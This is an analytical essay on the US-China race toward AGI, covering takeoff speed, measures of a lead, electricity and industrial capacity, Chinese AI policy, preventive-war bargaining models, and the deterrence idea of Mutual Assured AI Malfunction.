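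These adjustments are educated guesses. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and that he didn't expect much new evidence on takeoff within the next year.

### Two ways to measure a lead

One way to judge a lead is to compare it with the length of the takeoff. If the leader is six months ahead, its rival will be halfway through a one-year takeoff when the leader reaches superintelligence, but nine-tenths of the way through a five-year takeoff. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would cover between half and all of a takeoff of Lifland's median length.

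This understates the gap if progress accelerates, because more progress then happens in the last months than in the first. The table shows how much of the total progress a rival six months behind still has to make when the leader finishes. It assumes that the pace rises by a steady percentage and that the leader and the rival go through the same stages at the same speed.

| How much the pace rises during the takeoff | One-year takeoff | Five-year takeoff |
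|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 10% |
| 5-fold | 69% | 19% |
| 400-fold, as in *Takeoff Forecast* | 95% | 45% |

A long takeoff that speeds up sharply at the end can leave the rival nearly as far behind as a short takeoff at a steady pace.

The other measure converts the lead into years of ordinary progress:

gap in years of ordinary progress = lead in years × research speed-up

At the 25-fold speed-up that *AI 2027* reaches in August 2027, a six-month lead equals 12.5 years of progress at the normal pace. Counting back 12.5 years from the end of 2026 gives mid-2014, three years before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. At a threefold speed-up, the same lead equals 1.5 years. In a survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, METR (2025) defined rapid acceleration as anything above threefold, so even acceleration that counts as rapid may leave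 the follower fairly close.

The figure of 12.5 years needs two corrections. First, it counts only algorithmic progress. If the supply of chips kept growing at its usual rate, overall progress would be 13 times faster, and the gap would be 6.5 years. Second, it assumes that algorithmic progress was 25 times faster throughout the six months. If the speed-up climbed from 5 to 25, it would average about 12, and the gap in algorithmic progress alone would be about six years.

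Neither measure says how much military or political power the gap would bring.

### Why a lead could matter without a sudden jump

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a single project could come to dominate even in a gradual takeoff. Many people have assumed this couldn't happen, because other countries and companies would never be far behind. Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, and still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

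Kokotajlo argues from military history. New warships repeatedly made whole fleets obsolete within a decade or so, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. A country 30 years ahead of everyone else could therefore have conquered them. If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, the same advantage takes 0.3 to 3 years to build up.

Leads of that length are common in technology. To keep one, a project would use everyone else's published discoveries and hide its own. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research, because they depend on people and institutions that would not speed up. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

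His example of a lead that shrinks to six months is weaker than he made it sound. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but a speedup of 10 to 100 times gives 5 to 50 years. Six months reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is 60 times faster.

Kokotajlo himself later found that he had made a more serious mistake, confusing a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 ideas a year, the lead is one year. If research then becomes ten times faster for both, the rival needs only five or six weeks to find those ideas, and the leader needs 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead. A leader that gets most of its ideas from public research will struggle to build up that many.

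He withdrew the original argument but kept parts of it. He still believed a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in a soft takeoff, and that such leads were fairly common. He also thought that if one company did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, it could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. The revised argument supports the narrower claim that a slow takeoff can produce a dominant power if the leader does much of the research itself and keeps it secret.

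Secrecy is harder to maintain over a longer period. Suppose, for illustration, that China carries out one major theft of American models or methods every two years on average, at random times. The United States would have about a 60% chance of getting through a one-year takeoff without a theft, but only about an 8% chance of getting through a five-year one. Better security would improve these odds but hinder research. AI Futures Project expects that if a government isolated researchers on a military base and banned their phones, many would quit.

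Even a successful theft might not close the gap, because China would still have fewer chips, as in *AI 2027*.

### From better models to national power

A laboratory's lead in AI gives its country an advantage only when people put the better AI to use. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that this will be slow. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish inventing AI methods from developing applications and adopting them. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators adapt slowly.

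A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with a language model for lawyers. Training the model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. By this account, most advances in generative AI so far have been inventions. The two computer scientists also doubt that benchmarks and exam results are much use for judging economic value, because they measure progress in methods.

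If they are right, a six-month lead in models would matter little to the balance of power. A rival could catch up in the laboratory while hospitals, ministries and armed forces in both countries were still working out how to use the previous generation of models. Even a 12.5-year gap in algorithms might close before it had much effect.

The slow-adoption argument is weaker for the uses that matter most in a short crisis. An AI company that automates its own research needs no outside customers and few permits. Intelligence agencies can also use a new model for cyberattacks without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. A fast takeoff could therefore still happen inside a laboratory, but slow adoption makes it less likely to quickly change factories and armies, which depend on physical growth as well as better software.

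### Whether a late start would mean a faster takeoff

People often forecast long timelines and slow takeoff together, and the December 2025 model gives some support for this. Feedback was at least as strong as in the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all its simulations, but in 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. In one run with later dates, the Automated Coder arrived in January 2040 and superintelligence took another four years and two months. With a setting that made AI's coding ability grow faster, the takeoff took 2.7 years. A likely reason later takeoffs are slower is that the forecasters expect investment in chips and researchers to grow more slowly in the 2030s, so new hardware helps less.

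Kokotajlo was not sure this relationship was right. He suggested a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because huge numbers of chips would have piled up by then. The first methods to reach the necessary level would probably also waste a lot of compute, leaving AI researchers plenty of easy improvements to make.

One of these views concerns how fast the supply of chips grows during the takeoff, and the other concerns how many chips already exist when it begins. Even growth of 50% a year, which is slow by recent standards, would make the world's stock of chips about 26 times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

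The effect of the accumulated stock of chips on takeoff speed depends on why AGI was late. If researchers had been missing an idea, they might find it when companies already had far more chips than the new method needed. Companies could then immediately run many copies of the AI and many experiments, and the takeoff could be over in months. If AGI was late because it needed far more compute than expected, the first system would use most of the available chips, leaving few for experiments, and further progress might have to wait for new factories.

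If AGI arrives late, it could therefore bring back the most dangerous feature of the 2027 story, but with a stronger China. A government that relaxed because AGI had not arrived by 2030 could be less prepared for a sudden takeoff than one that had expected AGI in 2027.

### When a slow takeoff calms the rivalry

A slow takeoff calms the rivalry most when both countries progress at a similar pace and speed up gradually. The follower then reaches each capability a few months after the leader, and the leader never gets far enough ahead to dictate terms. Losing the lead briefly is also less disastrous, so it is easier to stop and investigate a model that seems misaligned. But a country with a six-month lead can still pause for only six months before a rival that keeps working catches up, whether the takeoff lasts one year or five.

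If one country is consistently slower, a longer takeoff gives the gap more time to grow. Suppose two countries start level, but one has fewer chips and works at half the other's pace. It falls behind by half the length of the takeoff, which is six months after one year and two and a half years after five. A slow takeoff that began in 2027 could follow this pattern for as long as China remained short of chips, and Chinese leaders would have years to watch their position get worse.

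The chip balance might also change during a slow takeoff. A five-year takeoff that began in 2027 would end in 2032, by which time China could be expanding its own chip production quickly. American officials would then see their advantage shrinking before superintelligence arrived, and might try to use it while they still could.

Neither government would know at the start how long the takeoff would last. By Lifland's December estimates, if superintelligence had not arrived within a year of the Automated Coder, there would still be about a 43% chance of it arriving in the following two years. Both governments could spend several years believing that the decisive months were about to begin.

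## Electricity, factories and adoption in a longer contest

In a two-year race, the United States and China each have to rely on roughly the power stations, factories and engineers they had at the start. Over ten years, each can greatly expand its electricity supply, train new engineers and get most of its companies using AI. China is ahead in electricity and manufacturing, while the United States is ahead in investment, alliances and attracting foreign researchers.

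### Electricity

China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025. The Chinese figures below come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (Peterson, 2026) gives the official American generation total from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The American figure for new capacity is an EIA projection reported in *China adds power 7x more than the US in 2025*.

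| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 4,430 TWh | 10,575 TWh |
| Increase over 2024 | about 120 TWh (2.8%) | about 480 TWh (4.8%) |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | about 63 GW | about 540 GW |

New capacity is only a rough guide to new supply, because solar panels and wind turbines produce well below their maximum most of the time. Solar made up 31% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but only 11% of its generation. Even so, China's generation grew by more in 2025 than all American data centres are expected to use in 2030, which is 426 TWh according to a forecast that Chan (2026) cited in testimony to a House committee.

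If annual electricity generation in both countries kept growing at 2025 rates, China would add about 1,000 TWh in two years and the United States about 250. After ten years, the United States would have added 1,400 TWh and China 6,300, more than the United States now generates in total.

The immediate problem for American AI companies is connecting new data centres to the grid. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that the United States has enough energy but cannot connect them quickly enough. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* says the wait can be seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. CSIS also reports that the largest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity to run the chips they already own. IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S* says that Chinese projects can go from planning to operation in months.

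Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a collection of its research, includes an article arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The collection also shows that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which would be hard to explain if companies could not find power. Companies can avoid the grid, as xAI did when it rented portable gas generators for its Memphis site because a grid connection would have taken too long. This is expensive, but AI companies can afford it because electricity is a small part of their computing costs.

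### What cheap power can make up for

IEEE ComSoc reports that data centres in China can pay less than half what American ones pay for electricity. Many are moving to western regions with surplus wind and solar power, such as Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has its Horinger site. The lower price helps make up for Chinese chips that use more power to do the same work.

According to a reader's comment on *Actually power plants may be an AI training bottleneck*, an Nvidia H100 costs about $30,000 and uses about 2 kilowatts, a generous allowance for the chip and its supporting equipment. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it uses about $1,750 of electricity a year, or $7,000 over four years. If Chinese chips need twice as much power for the same work, but Chinese data centres pay half as much per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for that work costs the same in both countries.

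| The same computing work for four years | Chips | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chips, power at 10 cents | $30,000 | $7,000 | $37,000 |
| Chinese chips, power at 10 cents | $30,000 | $14,000 | $44,000 |
| Chinese chips, power at 5 cents | $30,000 | $7,000 | $37,000 |
| Chinese chips at twice the price, power at 5 cents | $60,000 | $7,000 | $67,000 |

In the third row, cheap power offsets the entire efficiency gap. It offsets little of the chips' price, since even free electricity would save only $7,000. The last row may be closer to Huawei's position. The AI Futures Project noted that one of Huawei's systems needs about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's for the same performance, which might double the manufacturing cost. Huawei could keep some of that extra cost out of its prices by accepting a lower profit.

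None of this produces more chips. The number a country can run is whichever of these is smaller:

chips it owns, or power available ÷ power per chip

Huawei's AI chip output for 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. At 4 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, these chips would use 3.5 gigawatts, or 0.3% of the electricity China already generates. China can already power all of them, so doubling its electricity supply would not increase the number it could run.

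The situation changes once China has plenty of chips. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Even if those were no more efficient than today's chips, they would use 420 to 630 TWh a year. China's electricity generation grew by about that much in 2025, so the country could power them.

The United States has far more chips than China, so it could run short of power sooner. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of about 100 million H100s in 2028. If efficiency improves by 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, the chips made in 2028 would use about 230 TWh a year, nearly twice the amount by which American generation grew in 2025. Many of those chips will go abroad, but Nvidia will also make more in 2029.

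### Factories, robots and engineers

Chinese industry, including mining and utilities, produced 41.7 trillion yuan of value added in 2025, or about $5.8 trillion, and grew by 5.8%. It made 773,000 industrial robots, 28% more than the year before, and 34.8 million motor vehicles. Its larger industrial companies used about 74% of their capacity, so some could make more without building new factories.

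The vehicles matter because a humanoid robot needs much the same parts as a car. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) lists metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors, and expects the robots to cost tens of thousands of dollars if companies make as many of them as cars. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

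Today's robots cannot do that, mainly because their control software isn't good enough. Binder thinks the hardware is already adequate, since people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled work since the 1940s. American companies are strong in control software. Chan considers Waymo and Tesla the leaders in self-driving technology, and Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence among the best at models for controlling robots. But he doubts that American companies could increase production as fast as Chinese ones. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, made more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025. That is too few to affect the balance of power, but a country with the supply chain could make a great many once the software worked, though not in time for a crisis in 2027.

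The number of engineers also matters more in a longer contest. China has four times as many people as the United States and produces twice as many science and engineering PhDs. The AI Futures Project expected this to make little difference to AI research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. But engineers improving battery factories or power lines depend much less on AI chips. If AGI arrives in 2036, people will do most of this work for another ten years, and China has more engineers to do it.

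### China's plan for adoption

China already has a plan with dates in the 2030s. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), the country's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and tells companies to use AI in design, testing, production and service. There are three deadlines:

- By 2027, "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents should have a penetration rate above 70%.
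- By 2030, the rate should be above 90%, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth.
- By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of development, as an intelligent economy and smart society.

China could get a long way towards its 70% target by selling people new phones, because the State Council's examples of smart devices include AI smartphones, cars and watches. That would do little for its factories. Under a later, more specific plan for manufacturing, the government will select 1,000 companies as models for others (*Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET). These goals don't show how much Chinese companies use AI now.

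Armed forces are harder to compare, since much of what they do with AI is secret. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes a Chinese system for moving commercial technology into the military, with the Communist Party clearly in charge of the companies. The American military's relationship with AI companies is less stable. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. But American forces were using the company's Claude, a leading model, in wartime operations in Iran at the time.

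Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of making up for weaker models through faster adoption. On this account, China expects to need ten years to catch up in chips and accepts that its models will be one or two years behind until then, but hopes to win by putting them into robots, drones and factories faster than the United States does. The essay bases this mainly on private conversations, so it is weak evidence of official policy. The strategy makes sense if AI improves slowly. If American models reached superintelligence while Chinese models were still a year away, having more drones and humanoid robots would probably not make up the difference.

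### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Experts disagree about whether China's government is trying to build AGI. Chan told Congress that it is not, and that Chinese officials see AI as a general-purpose technology for improving other industries. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) likewise called the idea of a race powerful but misleading. Spending plans seem to support this view. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

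Johnson (2025), in a brief for the Jamestown Foundation, reached the opposite conclusion, that AGI had become part of China's modernisation strategy. He cited AI Plus and its three deadlines, and how the state was mobilising laboratories and companies together. AI Plus has thus served as evidence for both views. Its numerical targets concern adoption, which fits Chan's reading better, but it also calls for basic research into new kinds of models and for very large computing clusters.

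China's five-year plan of March 2026 gave Johnson's side more direct support. In it, the government calls for the country to "explore pathways" towards AGI, separately from work on general-purpose language models. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", because the plan's summary does not mention AGI and the government cares more about near-term problems such as a shrinking workforce.

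Qian claims that many Chinese scientists mean something different by AGI. They expect it to need a body, so that it can act in the physical world and learn from the results. This would be slower than having AI write the code for its own successor. It would suit China, which has many factories and few chips, and would give it time to make more chips. One of the scientists, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo in April 2025.

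Meanwhile, Chinese companies are automating their own research without describing it as a race to AGI. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. After the release of two strong Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, another article in The Wire China said it was wrong to assume that companies focused on adoption weren't interested in AGI.

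The evidence fits a Chinese government that prioritizes adoption and is keeping AGI open as an option. Export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so low spending does not prove a lack of ambition. The government could also change its priorities over ten years, and the power stations and factories it built for other reasons would then be available for AI.

### American advantages over ten years

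The biggest American advantage is money. Brookings cites a projection that the United States will have spent more than $2.8 trillion on AI computing infrastructure by 2029. Most of this is private. Segal puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-military AI research in fiscal 2025. Cloud companies can rent out their data centres to customers while they wait for AGI, and American developers earn far more from their models than Chinese companies that give theirs away. But private investors might lose patience if AGI had not arrived by 2033. AI Plus calls for "patient capital", which a state can supply for longer than private investors can, although a state can also waste the money.

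The United States also has more useful allies. The Netherlands supplies lithography machines, Taiwan supplies chips and South Korea supplies memory. Allies also provide markets, and together with the United States they produce more than half of the world's output. They do not add much computing power themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that one Amazon site in Indiana seems to have more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined.

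Immigration partly makes up for America's smaller population. China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, but the United States attracts the most talented ones, according to Segal. In a two-year race, America starts with a strong team. Over ten years, it would have to keep attracting people, and it could lose this advantage through its own visa policy much faster than China could change its population size.

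### The industrial explosion

The comparisons so far assume that people run the factories. An industrial explosion would begin when AI and robots could build more factories and robots with little human labour. Today, a company that builds a second factory has to find workers for it. If factories could produce their own robot workers, they could use most of their output to expand, and growth would compound.

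In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the transformation into three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. The first phase needs no robots, so it could start quickly in any country with many workers and factories. They also discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one.

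Binder estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using official American tables of what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017. He calculated that with the same production methods, it could double its output about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Growth would be slower at first because the economy would start with hardly any suitable robots. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. Binder assumes that AGI can do nearly all physical work, which is the hardest part to establish.

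When growth is this fast, small differences in the growth rate soon become large differences in size. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year and a Chinese one that grows by 100%. The first multiplies by 2.5 each year and the second by 2, so their ratio changes by:

(2.5 ÷ 2)ᵗ = 1.25ᵗ after t years

If the two economies start at the same size, the faster-growing one is 1.6 times as large as the other after two years, 3.1 times after five and 9.3 times after ten. At more familiar growth rates, such as 5% and 2.5%, it would be only 27% larger after ten years.

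Binder writes that a two-year head start means four times the production, but this is true only once output doubles every year. Suppose the United States gets AGI two years before China, and each country's electricity generation then follows Binder's path from the date it gets AGI, doubling after four years, again after two more, and every year from then on. Because China starts with 2.4 times as much generation, the United States would not overtake it until about six and a half years after reaching AGI. If a crisis ended within two years, the industrial explosion would barely have started.

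Growth might also accelerate as economies get larger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models this with the equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k sets the strength of the feedback. A country twice as large starts out growing twice as fast. If two countries start at sizes 2 and 1 and k is 0.04 per year, they grow at first by 8% and 4% a year. After ten years their sizes are 10 and 1.7, so the ratio between them has risen from two to six. The equation makes the larger economy infinite after twelve and a half years, so it can only describe a limited period.

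By this reasoning, the largest economy would eventually outgrow everyone else without fighting them. Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with each other grow as a group, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%. It considers the same outcome possible for China, especially if superintelligence requires a massive industrial build-out.

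The objection that Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems to foreign manufacturers. German workers, for example, might follow an American AI's instructions to build robots in a German factory, and those robots would build more there. Washington could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose the revenue, and Chinese AI companies might get the customers.

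## When each side would have reason to attack

A government that expects to grow weaker relative to a rival may be tempted to attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this preventive war. In the short-timeline stories, China has this motive. If China's chip supply catches up in the 2030s, the United States could have it instead.

### Why a declining state might fight

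War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on who would win should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they sometimes fail to. One reason is that states hide their strength and resolve, so each may misjudge the other. Another, the commitment problem, applies even when neither side misjudges the other. A rising state would like to promise that it will be generous later, but once it is stronger it will have reason to break the promise, and no court can stop it.

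On this account, a declining state can have reason to attack even if it doesn't fear being attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once it is weaker. Before 1914, German leaders watched Russia's army grow and expected Russia to push harder in the Balkans, which could have broken up Austria-Hungary without any invasion of Germany. Russia could have promised to hold back, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

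The Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* have a similar fear. An American government with superintelligence could dictate terms on trade, Taiwan and perhaps China's own political system, even if it never invaded. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the larger danger.

### A two-period case

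Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. The declining state would win with probability p1 now and p2 later. War costs it c whenever it fights, and it counts a gain in the second period as worth d times a gain in the first. If it fights now, it expects:

fight = p1 + d × p1 − c

If it waits, its rival can give it at most the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period the rival is stronger, and will offer only as much as the decliner could get by fighting then, which is p2 − c:

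wait = 1 + d × (p2 − c)

The decliner does better by fighting when:

d(p1 − p2) > (1 − p1) + (1 − d)c

The left side is what it loses by growing weaker. On the right, 1 − p1 is the most its rival can add now to keep the peace, and (1 − d)c is what it saves by delaying the cost of a war.

If the decliner cares equally about both periods, d is 1 and the cost of war, c, doesn't affect its decision. It loses c either way, by fighting now or by getting a worse offer from its rival later. If its chance of winning now, p1, is 0.7, it fights when that chance is about to fall by more than 0.3, to below 0.4. It would fight if it expected a fall to 0.3, but not if it expected a fall to 0.6.

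Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the two sides would save by not fighting. He measures the cost of war as the share of the prize that fighting destroys for good. For patient states, the condition for war becomes:

fall in the chance of winning × share of the prize that survives > share that war destroys

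If war destroys 10% of the prize, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough to give a side reason to attack. If it destroys 30%, the fall must exceed 43 points, and if it destroys half, no fall is large enough.

### What nuclear weapons change

A war between the United States and China could destroy far more than half of the prize. The cost of war, c, dropped out of the two-period case only because it was smaller than p2. If c is larger than p2, the rival can take the entire prize in the second period without provoking a war, so waiting is worth 1 to the decliner. With p1 at 0.7, fighting is worth 1.4 − c, so the decliner prefers to wait once c exceeds 0.4, even if it expects to lose everything in the second period.

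In an essay 30 years later for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming strike would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb in a single operation that nobody could rehearse. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction rather than a wrestling match, because the side that cares more can outbid a stronger one by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. China would therefore keep much of its bargaining power where its most vital interests are at stake, even against an American superintelligence.

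If Fearon is right, neither government has a good reason to start an all-out war over AGI. One remaining danger is that a government might try something more limited, such as sabotage, a blockade or a single strike, and then lose control of the escalation. The declining state's military plans seem to matter here. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, studied twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945, and argued that war is likely when the declining state has a strategy of manoeuvre, which offers hope of a quick win, and unlikely when it can expect only a war of attrition. A government that believed it could disable its rival's data centres overnight would have the same hope of a quick win.

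The other danger is that leaders may believe something false. Karl Mueller of RAND, a policy research organisation, argues in the same collection that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concluded from another RAND paper, Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that experts who warn officials about powerful AI may also give them a motive to attack, because the race makes war more likely if people believe in the technology. Clark does not think this settles whether to keep officials uninformed, and a surprised government could easily panic too.

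### Who is declining, and when

| Situation | Who expects to lose ground | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2029, fast takeoff | China | Within months |
| Slow takeoff from 2027, China still short of chips | China | Over several years |
| Late arrival, China catching up in chips | United States, until a takeoff begins | Over several years |
| Late arrival, once a fast takeoff begins | Whichever country is behind | Within months |

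In the first situation, China has the strongest motive to attack and very little time to act. Its position could collapse within one period of the model, and the United States could not dissuade it from attacking by offering a few months of generous terms.

In the third situation, the roles are reversed and the United States would have reason to attack. Under the more optimistic projections for Chinese industry, China's chip output could match America's between about 2035 and 2037. If AGI had not yet been built, an American president who took office in 2033 might see the country's main advantage shrinking every year. The danger would be greatest if officials also believed that AGI was near, because the side with more chips when it arrived could start the takeoff ahead.

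History gives some reason to doubt that the United States would attack. According to *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), declining authoritarian leaders had often chosen preventive war, but no democracy had ever started one. But there have been few declining democracies to study, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The finding is also about wars, and a president might see sabotage differently. In *AI 2027*, the President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent while America is still ahead.

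Washington could also slow its decline by tightening export limits on chipmaking machines, which would be less drastic than attacking. This would keep the United States from becoming the declining power, but China would remain the declining power for longer. An export policy can remove both countries' fears only if it leads both to expect a stable balance.

Fearon's model suggests that a rising state may also avoid attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers once did this when they expanded by letting rivals gain territory too, a practice they called compensation. Selling chips to China during an American takeoff could serve the same purpose. Selling them would reassure Beijing more than renting them out, because the United States could end a rental as soon as it no longer needed China's goodwill. But the chips would strengthen a rival that might not have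 attacked anyway.

The model has only one declining state at a time, because both states share the same estimate of who would win. Real governments do not share an estimate, so in 2033 officials in Washington might focus on Chinese chip factories while officials in Beijing focused on American AI models, and each government might conclude that its own chances of winning were falling.

### Whether a slower shift is safer

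A longer version of the model shows how much the pace of decline matters. Suppose there are five periods, the decliner values them all equally, and its cost of war is below 0.3. Its chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3, either at once or in four equal steps. If it fights in the first period, it expects 0.7 of the prize in each of the five periods. If it waits, it can get the whole prize in the first period, but after that only what it could win by fighting in the second.

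| Chance of winning in each period | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Gain from fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 3.5 − c | 2.2 − c | 1.3 |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 3.5 − c | 3.4 − c | 0.1 |

Spreading out the decline removes most, but not all, of the temptation to attack. Each step is only 0.1, which was too small to cause war in the two-period case, but the declining side still slightly prefers to fight because it expects further steps. Krainin (2015) found more generally that slow but persistent shifts in power can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. A little impatience is enough to reverse the preference. If the declining side valued each period 10% less than the one before, and war cost it 0.2, it would wait.

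A slower shift therefore leaves more room for a bargain, but it also gives the two countries more years in which something else could start a crisis. A 20% annual chance of war over two years would produce a 36% chance overall, about the same as a 4.4% annual chance over ten years. A ten-year contest is therefore safer overall only if its annual risk is several times lower than that of a two-year contest.

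Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about which effect is larger. Fearon thinks it plausible that short timelines are more destabilising, because they leave more room for panic. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, also worries about speed, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and considers the long wait the most dangerous part, because neither government can tell how far the other has got. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks a faster and more visible race could be calmer.

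Her argument depends on the word "visible". She assumes that governments can observe test results and the scale of each other's training, which they could not do in a race between secret projects. More information also does not always calm a rivalry. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain about Hitler's aims. If American officials could measure China's progress exactly and saw that China was about to overtake them, they might become more willing to act. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty may increase the pressure for preventive action, but that leaders may also hesitate to take great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is.

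### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government that fears a rival's AI project could attack the project instead of the country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. It calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. On this account, if a state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will expect to suffer whether it succeeds or loses control of the system, so they will sabotage the project. A state that knows this will not try.

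The saboteurs would have a ladder of options:

- They could begin by spying on the developer's staff and messages.
- Hackers or blackmailed insiders could secretly spoil training data, damage model weights or make chips fail more often.
- An open cyberattack could shut down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
- Missiles could destroy the data centre itself.
- As a last resort, a state could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

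Covert sabotage would be hard to recognise, because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers are already in a state of MAIM, because sabotage is fairly easy to carry out and hard to prevent.

In the two-period case, sabotage is a way for the decliner to stop p2 from falling with less harm to itself than a major war would bring. That makes a major war less necessary, but it also means that a government might act over a smaller expected loss. Sabotage only delays a project, though. A six-month delay would take up half of a one-year takeoff but only a twentieth of a ten-year effort. In a long contest, saboteurs would have to strike repeatedly, risking discovery and retaliation each time.

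### How the conditions for MAIM change with time

Rivals must be able to find a project before they can threaten it. Today's largest data centres, such as Huawei's at Horinger, are easy to find in satellite images. By 2035 a dangerous project would have far more ordinary data centres to hide among. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model. If that number halved every year, a model that needed a one-gigawatt site in 2027 would need about four megawatts in 2035. The front-runner would probably still use a giant site to stay ahead, so these changes would do more to hide a follower or a country breaking a treaty than to hide the front-runner.

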